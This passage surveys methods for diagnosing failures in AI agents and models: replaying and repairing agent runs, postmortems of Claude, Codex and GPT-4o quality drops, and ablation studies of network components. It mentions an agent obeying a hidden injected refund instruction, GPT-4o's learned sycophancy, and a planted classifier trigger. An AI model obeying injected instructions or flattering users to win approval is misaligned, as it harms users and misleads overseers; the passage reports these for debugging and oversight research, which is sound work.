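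Often the agents could not carry out the correction. In one run, the browsing agent was told to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for this and scrolled down only one screen. After the researchers added the tool and improved the agent's handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three of the inconclusive cases. The failed corrections had shown that an agent lacked an ability, which better instructions could not fix.

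*Causal Agent Replay* gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent decides to obey and then issues the refund. Issuing the refund is the harmful action, but it follows almost automatically from the decision to obey. If the agent makes that decision again, it may refuse, whereas redoing only the refund step would change little.

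However, redoing an early step also means redoing every later one, so even a harmless first step can seem to affect the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which restarting still significantly changes the outcome. Restarting at step *t* is the same as continuing from *h*ₜ₋₁, so this rule finds the last step before the prefix value becomes too small to distinguish from zero.

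In the six-step example, the agent's chance of success drops most at step 3, but the rule would pick step 5 or step 6, depending on the number of reruns, because it finds the last chance to save the run. In the synthetic run that *Causal Agent Replay* used to validate the rule, a single middle step determined the outcome, so the rule and the largest drop would both have pointed to it. In another synthetic run, which failed only if two steps both went wrong, the Shapley estimator gave those steps almost equal credit, 0.44 and 0.45.

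REFLECT's controls are harder to interpret. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), REFLECT tests repairs at temperature 0, which makes a language model's output as predictable as possible, but runs its controls at 0.2. The repaired runs and the controls therefore differ in randomness as well as in the repair.

Ge and colleagues adapt spectrum-based methods from software engineering. They run each failed task 20 more times, and a language model converts the logs into lists of actions and their results, grouping those that mean the same thing. A formula similar to Ochiai then ranks the actions. The method works because a team of agents can act differently each time it attempts the same task.

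The method identified the right agent in 57.6% of the failures in Who&When and the right action in 29.4%. With the ordinary Ochiai formula, it identified the right action in 21.7%. The average diagnosis took 105 minutes. The method ranks recurring errors higher, so an error that happened only in the recorded run would rank low even if it caused that failure. The method is therefore better at explaining why a team tends to fail at a task than why it failed in a particular run.

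### Repaired, or only run again

An edited run may succeed only because the agents got another chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 successful runs by teams of agents and ran each task three more times with the same settings. Even with the language model at temperature 0, 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. Since outcomes vary this much between identical attempts, a failed run may also succeed on a retry without any repair.

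The researchers then tried to repair 536 failed runs on web tasks. Starting again, up to three times, rescued 6.9% of them. Asking the agent team to reflect on its failed answer rescued 4.3%, and adding a critic rescued 3.7%, so neither kind of feedback did better than extra attempts.

Some of the rescued runs had not fixed the original fault either. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the team never obtained the weather records. On a rerun, the team guessed 30% from general knowledge, and the benchmark counted the answer as correct.

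Luan and colleagues had more success with a single correction at a step that showed signs of trouble, such as a repeated action or a broken constraint. This rescued 20.1% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for restarts from a random step with no guidance. The difference is too large to attribute to extra attempts. But the two methods differed in both the step and the guidance, so the experiment does not show how many runs restarting from the suspicious step would have rescued without the correction.

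*MASIF* shows why that comparison matters. It restarted failed runs of a team of agents that solves maths problems from the middle, without changing anything, and 42.1% succeeded. Correcting a step gave no clear additional benefit. DoVer reports a 49% success rate on a similar system and similar problems, though the underlying language models may differ. If every failed run had a 42% chance of succeeding without an edit, a useless edit would still pass DoVer's test, which requires two successes in three attempts, 38% of the time. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two feedback methods that fixed none of 26 failures, but neither method restarted a run from the middle.

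Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include this control for every repair. They restore a run, replace one action and let the agent continue five times. They also restore it to the same point, replay the original action and continue five times. The score is

repair effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

Their 62 failed runs come from a simulated online shop where agents handle refunds, recalls and stock. They excluded failures that often turned into successes when restarted before the first irreversible action. Even so, restarting from a random step with the original action succeeded 27.7% of the time.

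The best of 13 language models proposed repairs that raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the control, so some repairs do much more than provide another attempt. Other repairs did harm, as on one task where three of five continuations succeeded with the original action and none succeeded with a model's replacement. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

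Canale and Soulis also had some of the models watch runs as they happened, without knowing which would fail. Each model could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair effect was 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished failures, but 30.6 when it intervened live on the same runs. It often intervened early by making the agent read something, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. The other three models tested both ways showed no significant difference between the two.

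Chance also affects which failures a method can repair. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries corrected steps and reruns what follows. In three trials on the same 12 failed maths problems, it repaired seven, eight and six of them.

### A repair for one agent may not suit another

Developers sometimes test repairs with a stronger model than the one that will use them. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, measured the cost of this. They define the net gain from replacing action *aₜ* with *a*′ as

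*R*ₑ = *p*ₑ(*h*ₜ, *a*′) − *p*ₑ(*h*ₜ, *aₜ*),

where *p*ₑ is the chance of success if agent *e* carries out the rest of the run. The gain depends on *e*, because a capable agent may recover from an error that would defeat a weaker one.

In one example from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the best repair for an agent with 7 billion parameters was to go to the fridge at the start. A related agent with 14 billion parameters usually succeeded from the start without any repair, so this one made no difference. It benefited most from going to the fridge at step 20, after the smaller agent's recorded actions had put it in a worse position.

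In ALFWorld, choosing repairs by testing them on the smaller agent itself raised its success rate by 71 points compared with choosing at random. Testing them on the larger agent instead reduced that gain by 25 points. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it reduced a possible gain of 16 points of reward by 7. For two agents of similar size, testing repairs on the other agent also led to worse choices than testing them on the agent being repaired. Running more tests on the larger agent helped little, since 20 continuations per repair led to no better choices than two with the smaller agent.

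The same problem arises when developers retrain an agent. After Liao and Liang trained the smaller agent on successful repairs, the repairs that the new versions chose for the old version were 55 to 60 points worse than those the old version chose for itself. The new versions could succeed after many different actions, so their results barely showed which repairs the old version needed. A related problem in HIRO was that old records no longer reflected what a worker could do.

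### When the restored state is different

These comparisons all assume that the overseer can restore the system to an earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption on 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed program, so any difference had to come from the environment. The restored data matched the saved data exactly, and each restored process used the same random seed as the original run.

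The continuations still differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved data did not include the random number generator's position in its sequence. Restoring that position made all 24 continuations match the original.

Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the fault, because every copy had the generator in the same wrong position. The five copies of each state agreed in all 24 cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing a restored run with the original, unedited run. They report that no such comparison has been published for DoVer, REFLECT or *Causal Agent Replay*.

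A prefix value is an average over many possible futures, so each continuation should have its own random events and need not match the original run exactly. If every continuation starts with the random number generator in the same state, all of them may meet the same tool failures, and 32 continuations would provide much less information than 32 independent ones. An overseer who wants to know what one edit would have changed in the recorded run also needs the original random events.

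The differences did not affect the final result in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, because the program always retried failed tools. A language model might instead change its plan after a failure, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) also separates the two issues and does not treat matching observations as evidence that a repair would work.

Outside services cause a further problem, because the overseer cannot restore them to their earlier state. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia returned a page the first time but rejected the request during the replay because it had received too many requests. *Causal Agent Replay* excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones in its demonstrations. To study the refund example safely, a developer would need a simulated payment service, because otherwise every continuation that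 reached the refund step would send real money.

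## Deployed assistants whose quality fell

Restarting an agent requires a record of a failed run. A company whose assistant serves millions of people may know only that complaints are increasing, and it may not be allowed to read the conversations behind them. Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, was in this position in August 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three faults that overlapped in time, all in the software that runs Claude rather than in the learned model.

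### Three faults at once

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. They became more frequent, and the company opened an investigation in late August.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| Servers produced stray characters | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September |
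| Servers dropped the likeliest next word | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollbacks from 4 to 12 September |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long documents, where Claude gave worse answers. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users had many misrouted messages, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first.

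The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or make obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic does not say what share of requests this fault or the third affected.

These faults produced contradictory reports, so an engineer looking for one cause would have found no model, date or symptom common to all of them. A person whose conversation was sent to the wrong server might get poor answers all afternoon, while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. Someone using Opus 4.1 might have seen Thai characters on 26 August and none on 29 August, just as complaints about Sonnet 4 were rising. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service never had more than 0.18% of their Sonnet 4 requests misrouted, and the other two faults did not affect them.

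### Why the evaluations missed them

A fault that affects few requests barely changes the average score. Suppose Claude succeeds at 70% of tasks on the right servers and 50% on the wrong ones (these figures are invented). Misrouting 0.8% of requests then lowers the overall success rate by only 0.16 points. By the formula for comparing two prompts, an 80% chance of detecting that drop would require about 1.3 million runs before the fault and as many after it. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about 3,300 runs before and 3,300 after would be enough. An engineer who already suspected the long-document servers could compare the two kinds of server directly with about 90 runs on each.

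Masking also weakened Anthropic's evaluations, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and a test that scores only the finished task can miss the damage. Anthropic plans to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers to catch errors like the misrouting, which a test can detect only if it passes through the faulty router.

The engineers therefore needed evidence beyond scores. Users reported specific examples and patterns, which helped to separate the faults. But Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could examine, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The company also had no clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's traffic change.

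Anthropic explains only briefly how it found the first two faults. The stray characters were distinctive and pointed to the software that generates text, and the company now checks for unexpected characters before deploying a change. The third fault took much more work.

### A workaround that hid another bug

Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and picking one of the most likely. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround.

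On 26 August 2025, they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method returned completely wrong results for certain configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The workaround had been hiding this bug, much as one faulty adder hid a faulty multiplier in the arithmetic circuit.

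The bug was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. They eventually isolated the bug in a small program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. This was a substitution test in which they replaced the hardware. It was conclusive because the operation is exactly specified to return the most probable tokens, so nobody had to judge whether the output was good.

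The diagnosis was less certain for individual models. In an interim notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, Anthropic listed a fault affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, its incident log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), added Opus 3 on the evidence of user complaints that fitted the bug. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway. A rollback takes less work than a diagnosis, and Anthropic could remove the bug from all the models without being sure which ones had it. It later switched to the exact method, accepting a small loss of speed.

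### Attaching complaints to machines and versions

OpenAI faced similar complaints that autumn about Codex, its programming agent. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex Team, 2025), the team redesigned the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had processed it. This gave them the kind of record that spectrum-based fault localization uses, with complaints in place of failed tests. They also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off, to reduce the number of possible causes.

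Some older hardware performed slightly worse in direct tests. A statistical model that predicted whether users would keep using Codex gave this finding some support, so the team retired the hardware. The direct tests are the stronger evidence, because users served by older machines might differ from other users. The team also found a bug in the software that constrains Codex's output. The bug could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence, and it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also summarises long conversations when they run out of room, and its performance fell with each summary. But the team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

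The Codex team tested every version from 0.40 onwards but may have missed a regression. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a developer named Fitch recounts reporting one in January 2026 that had been present since version 0.43.0, released on 1 October 2025. Programs that Codex launched could receive different environment settings from those in the user's own shell, and the system fell back silently to another way of working. Fitch adds that this happened only in release builds with certain set-ups. If Fitch's account is right, comparing versions was not enough because the tests did not use a set-up that triggered the fault.

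### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had to investigate a fall in quality again in March and April 2026, this time in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts that the company could quickly rule out the servers and the interface through which other developers use Claude. That left the code, settings and instructions in the products themselves, where it found three changes:

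- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code by default used medium instead of high reasoning effort, so Claude spent less time thinking.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from some sessions.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction told Claude to keep its messages short.

The first change worked as intended and every module met its specification, so a search for a malfunction would have found nothing. In internal tests, the change had slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. Anthropic considered this a good tradeoff until users disagreed.

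The second was a programming error. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it did so every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude had less and less record of why it had acted as it did. Users called Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also led to separate complaints that usage limits ran out too fast, because the deletions prevented the system from reusing stored input.

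Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug. An unrelated internal experiment interfered, and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. According to InfoQ (2026), employees had also been using different builds from those customers used. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

According to InfoQ, a user named Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first, with shallower reasoning. Anthropic has not confirmed all of her claims. Her traces documented the change in behaviour more precisely than a complaint could, but the behaviour alone would not show whether the cause was less reasoning effort or deleted reasoning, since either might make an agent edit too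 soon.

Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the other relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Code review can thus find a fault that tests of the running product miss. However, the engineers already knew that this change contained a bug, and they did not report how often the model flags sound code as faulty.

The third change limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in most final answers. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers ran an ablation that treated each line of the instructions as a module. They removed lines and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not give the number of test items, and with many lines and many evaluations some drops of 3% will occur by chance, though chance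 is less likely when two models show the same drop. The company attributes the harm to the line in combination with other changes to the instructions. Removing one line from the full set cannot show whether it would have been harmful without those other changes.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In all these cases, engineers could inspect the code or reverse one change at a time. OpenAI had a harder problem in April 2025, when the fault was in what a model had learned. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and it sometimes validated their doubts or encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's instructions that night and began returning to the previous version on Monday.

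OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. The update it describes included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, one of which added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial, and the combined model did well in offline evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable results.

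The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. Its measures included thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on such a test. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI's explanation changed within days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, on 2 May, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It called this an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

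This suggests that the changes interacted, but the published evidence does not establish that they did. The separate tests did not measure sycophancy, so each change could have added a little without anyone noticing. If three changes each raised the share of flattering answers by four percentage points, users might notice the 12-point rise even though no change affected another. To distinguish the two explanations, OpenAI would have to train a model with each combination of the changes and test it for sycophancy, which would take at least eight models for the three kinds of change it named. Neither account reports such an experiment, and returning to the old version reversed all the changes at once.

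The quick change to the instructions could also mislead an outside investigator. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared ChatGPT's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback and found differences that he thought could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the instructions on the Sunday to reduce the flattery, so at least some of the differences may have come from that fix. The new instructions helped, but this does not show that the old ones were at fault, because an instruction can partly suppress a habit that came from training.

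OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measured results are good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. These measures make OpenAI more likely to notice a bad update, but they would not show which training change was responsible.

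### Goblins traced to one reward

A year later, OpenAI did trace a learned habit to a particular reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit was mostly harmless, and it was easier to diagnose than sycophancy in one respect, because a computer can count how often a word appears.

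The first clue came from counting mentions of goblins separately for each personality that ChatGPT users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The count alone did not identify the cause, since people who chose that personality might also have been more likely to ask about fantasy games.

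The researchers then looked at training, comparing the scores that the reward signals had given to answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by the words would do so in about half. This test needs no retraining, because the answers and the rewards already exist. But answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, which could raise their scores. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself affected the score.

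The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but the habit also appeared without that personality. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it, which suggests that the habit had spread. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training examples helped to spread the habit, and its researchers found many creature words in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. An engineer who looked only at the setting where a fault appeared could therefore miss the part of training that produced it.

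OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the researchers found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even without the personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions and published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin references.

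## Parts inside one trained network

OpenAI found the reward that taught its models to mention goblins. Finding the part of a network that stores such a habit is a separate problem. A trained network usually comes with no list of modules, so the overseer has to choose which pieces to test, and those pieces may not have separate functions.

### Designed, emergent and imposed modules

Engineers design some modules into a network. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The boundaries between experts are clear, but training determines what each expert does. When Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues examined their model Mixtral in 2024, they found no obvious pattern in how the router chose experts by subject. It sent biology abstracts and philosophy papers to mostly the same experts, though it often sent a particular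 word or symbol to the same expert. In 2026, Salomone and colleagues published a test of whether experts work as separate modules, for which they had registered their hypotheses in advance. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) reports that most of those hypotheses failed.

Other modules may emerge in training without anyone planning them. To look for them, Filan, Casper and colleagues used an algorithm in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) that divided a network's neurons into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Trained networks usually divided more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of connection strengths.

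Strong connections do not prove that a group has its own function. In a follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Casper and colleagues compared the damage from ablating each group with the damage from ablating a random group of neurons. They also checked whether the neurons in a group responded to similar features of the input. Some groups were unusually important and some were unusually consistent, even when the researchers used only connection strengths to find them. But doing better than a random group is weak evidence of a separate function, because a group can do so while still sharing its function with the rest of the network.

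A network may also perform the same operation in several places. Csordás and colleagues (2021) searched for the weights that a network needs for each part of a task in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, and found that common networks fail to reuse weights for the same operation. An engineer who corrected the operation in one place could therefore leave the fault in another.

Developers can also divide a network into parts by controlling which training examples change which weights. Gururangan and colleagues did this in 2021 by giving each type of text its own expert in every layer. According to *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), disabling an expert then produced roughly the model that training without its type of text would have produced.

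### Ablating random sets of components

An overseer can avoid deciding on the groups in advance by starting with very small pieces. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) do this with a method called COAR in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. In most of their image classifiers, each piece, or component, is a filter, which responds to one pattern wherever it appears in the image. They measure the result by the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class, so a positive margin means the answer is right.

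For one image and a network called ResNet-50, which has 22,720 filters, COAR works as follows:

1. Choose 5% of the filters at random and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the network on the image and record the margin.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times with different random sets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from the set of filters left intact.

The linear model is

margin ≈ *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

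where *x*ᵢ is 1 if component *i* is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much the component adds to the margin, so a component with a negative weight pushes the network towards a wrong answer.

Shah and colleagues tested the predictions on new random sets of filters. On ResNet-50, the correlation between the predicted and actual margins was 0.65. Ablating each filter by itself and adding up the effects gave a correlation of 0.34. Squaring these figures shows that COAR accounts for about 42% of the variation and single ablations for about 12%. COAR did better on GPT-2, a small language model, with a correlation of 0.89 when 1% of the components were ablated. The predictions get worse as the share of ablated components moves away from the share used for fitting. On a smaller image classifier, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of ablated filters rose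 from 10% to 15%.

To choose an edit, COAR compares each component's weights on the target images, which the network gets wrong, with its weights on ordinary reference images:

τᵢ = (μᵢ(*T*) − μᵢ(*R*)) / √(σᵢ²(*T*)/|*T*| + σᵢ²(*R*)/|*R*|).

Here μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of the component's weight over the target images *T* or the reference images *R*. The edit ablates the components with the most negative τ, because they do the most harm on the target images relative to the reference images.

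| Images the network handles badly | Components ablated | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a planted trigger for the answer "airplane" | 25 of 2,306 | 37% | 84% |
| The worst-served group in a hair-colour test | 26 of 22,720 | 47% | 85% |
| The worst-served combination of bird and background | 210 of 22,720 | 64% | 83% |
| Objects with misleading words attached | 300 of 82,944 | 54% | 86% |

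These edits needed few examples. Ten images with and without the planted trigger were enough for that edit, which changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most one percentage point. The hair-colour edit had a larger effect, lowering overall test accuracy by 5%.

COAR can also correct a single answer. Ablating three filters changed one answer from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". Shah and colleagues could correct every wrong answer in the ImageNet validation set this way, one at a time, with a median loss of overall accuracy of at most 0.2%. Each edit passes the but-for test, but this is weak evidence that the ablated filters caused the mistake. There are nearly two trillion ways to choose three filters from 22,720, so some choice may correct the answer for almost any image. The edits in the table are better evidence, because they also worked on images that were not used to choose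 the components.

### When four components interact

A small invented network shows why a linear fit can choose a good edit and still make bad predictions. An image has a margin of −1, so the network gets it wrong. Component A adds 2 to the margin and component D adds 1. Components B and C together subtract 4, and they may do so in three different ways:

| | B and C do separate harm | Either one does all the harm | B's and C's errors partly cancel |
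|---|---|---|---|
| All components intact | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B or C ablated | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| B and C both ablated | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight of B, and of C, in the linear fit | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Correlation between fit and actual margins | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The fit in each column uses all 16 combinations of intact and ablated components. It gives B and C the same weights in every column, so it predicts that ablating B alone will raise the margin by 2. That prediction is right only in the first column. In the second, ablating B doesn't help, and in the third it makes the answer worse.

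Testing one component at a time gives the right result for each single ablation, but it would lead the engineer to keep B and C in the last two columns. The linear fit correctly predicts that ablating both raises the margin by 4. Averaging over many combinations reveals components that matter only when others are missing, which may be why COAR predicted so much better than single ablations on ResNet-50.

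COAR's correlation there was about the same as in the third column, so an engineer should run the edited network before trusting the predicted gain. Adding a joint term for B and C would make this small model exact, but ResNet-50 has about 258 million pairs of filters, too many to estimate separately from 100,000 ablations. Shah and colleagues suggest trying decision trees or other non-linear models instead.

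### The cost of Neuron Shapley

In the four-component example, the weights are also the Shapley values. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) had earlier estimated Shapley values for all the filters in an image classifier, Inception-v3. The network's 17,216 filters are too many for an exact calculation, so Ghorbani and Zou removed filters one by one in randomly sampled orders, replacing each filter's output with its average.

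Two shortcuts made this feasible. The first was to stop removing filters in a given order once the network's accuracy had collapsed, which usually happened after about a tenth of them were gone. The second was to stop sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a smaller network, the second shortcut alone cut the number of samples by a factor of about 11.

The calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million tests of the network, but they multiply 3,000 orders by fewer than 1,500 filters in each, which gives at most 4.5 million. Each test used 128 images, so even the lower figure means up to 576 million runs on single images. COAR would need as many runs to analyse about 5,800 images separately on ResNet-50. COAR therefore needs much less computation to diagnose a few mistakes, while Neuron Shapley gives each filter one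 value for the network's overall accuracy.

Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. To find faulty filters rather than important ones, Ghorbani and Zou looked for negative values in a network that judged gender from photographs and was much less accurate for black women. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9% on photographs they had not used to choose the filters. Average accuracy on this balanced set of faces rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy on the original kind of photograph fell slightly.

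### Later layers that make up for an ablation

Large language models complicate ablation because later layers can respond to the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a second part, the MLP, which processes the result. The researchers replaced one part's output with the same part's output on an unrelated statement and measured the change in the score of the model's preferred next word.

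They distinguish two measurements. The direct effect is the change in the final score when every later part keeps its original output. The total effect also includes the later parts' responses, so apart from a rescaling step at the end of the model,

total effect = direct effect + compensation.

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. If an attention layer there had contributed 10 points directly, ablating it would therefore lower the final score by only about 3. An overseer who ranked layers by ordinary ablation would greatly underestimate this layer's contribution. This is masking, as in the arithmetic circuit, except that here the compensation begins only after the overseer ablates the layer.

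Early layers show the opposite pattern. They have almost no direct effect on the final word but a large total effect, because later layers depend on them. An overseer who measured only direct effects would overlook them.

The compensation came from two sources. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, also lowered it less once the ablated layer had stopped raising it. At layer 23, changes in the later layers accounted for 92% of the variation in the response, and almost all of that came from the MLPs. McGrath and colleagues found this compensation in a model trained without any method that switches off random parts, which earlier researchers had suspected was the reason networks learn to compensate.

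Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that networks also compensate for the removal of individual attention heads, the smaller units within an attention layer. This happens on ordinary training text as well as on special tasks. Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the model's internal values to a standard size. If removing one head shrinks those values by a fifth, LayerNorm enlarges everything that remains by a quarter, even though no other head has taken over the removed head's function. Rushing and Nanda measured only direct effects, so they may have missed repair that works in other ways.

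The same drop after an ablation can come from two very different arrangements. Suppose one head contributes 10 points. A second head may be a backup that contributes 7 only when the first is missing, or a counterweight that subtracts 7 only when the first is working:

| | Second head is a backup | Second head is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads intact | 10 | 3 |
| First head ablated | 7 | 0 |
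| Second head ablated | 10 | 10 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the first head lowers the score by 3 points in both columns, and its direct effect is 10 in both. Ablating the second head distinguishes the two cases, because the score rises if that head is a counterweight and doesn't change if it is a backup.

Backups are therefore hard to find one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified eight backup heads. When the researchers ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. When they first removed the three heads that normally perform the task and ranked the others by how much their importance grew, the figure was 94%. This second method required knowing which three heads to remove, and an overseer facing an unfamiliar fault would not know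 that.

Other apparent repairs may come from counterweights, which already oppose a head in the undamaged model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair is largely of this kind. In the same task on GPT-2 small, all seven heads that fitted the paper's account of how the response depends on the size of the ablation were counterweights. If the first head's apparent repair is also a counterweight, the head's real contribution in normal use is 3 rather than 10, and the smaller effect measured by ablation better predicts what would happen if a developer removed the head.

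### Confining a behaviour to one region

Developers who can control training may be able to avoid this search. Ordinary training calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, working backwards from the output, and then adjusts all the weights. Cloud and colleagues change the backward calculation so that chosen examples adjust only a chosen region. For each point *v* in the network, the error signal becomes

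∂̃*L*/∂̃*v* = Σ α(*v*, *u*) × ∂̃*L*/∂̃*u* × ∂*u*/∂*v*,

where *L* is the error and the sum runs over the points *u* that *v* feeds into. In ordinary training every α is 1. Setting α to 0 for a particular example stops the error signal from passing back through that connection, so the weights behind it learn nothing from the example by that route. The network's calculation of its answer does not change.

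In one test, a network compressed handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the last 16. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. It could reproduce 5 to 9, but it drew almost the same blur for each digit from 0 to 4. The last 16 numbers therefore held very little information about those digits.

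In language models, the method can also capture related material that nobody labelled. The researchers routed only the word "California" to a single internal value, and that value also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, an effect they call absorption. This matters when labels are incomplete, because a model trained without the labelled examples can still learn the same thing from the unlabelled ones. When the researchers tried to remove a language model's knowledge of forests with only part of the relevant text labelled, routing the labelled text to one region of the network and then deleting that region worked better than leaving the text out of training.

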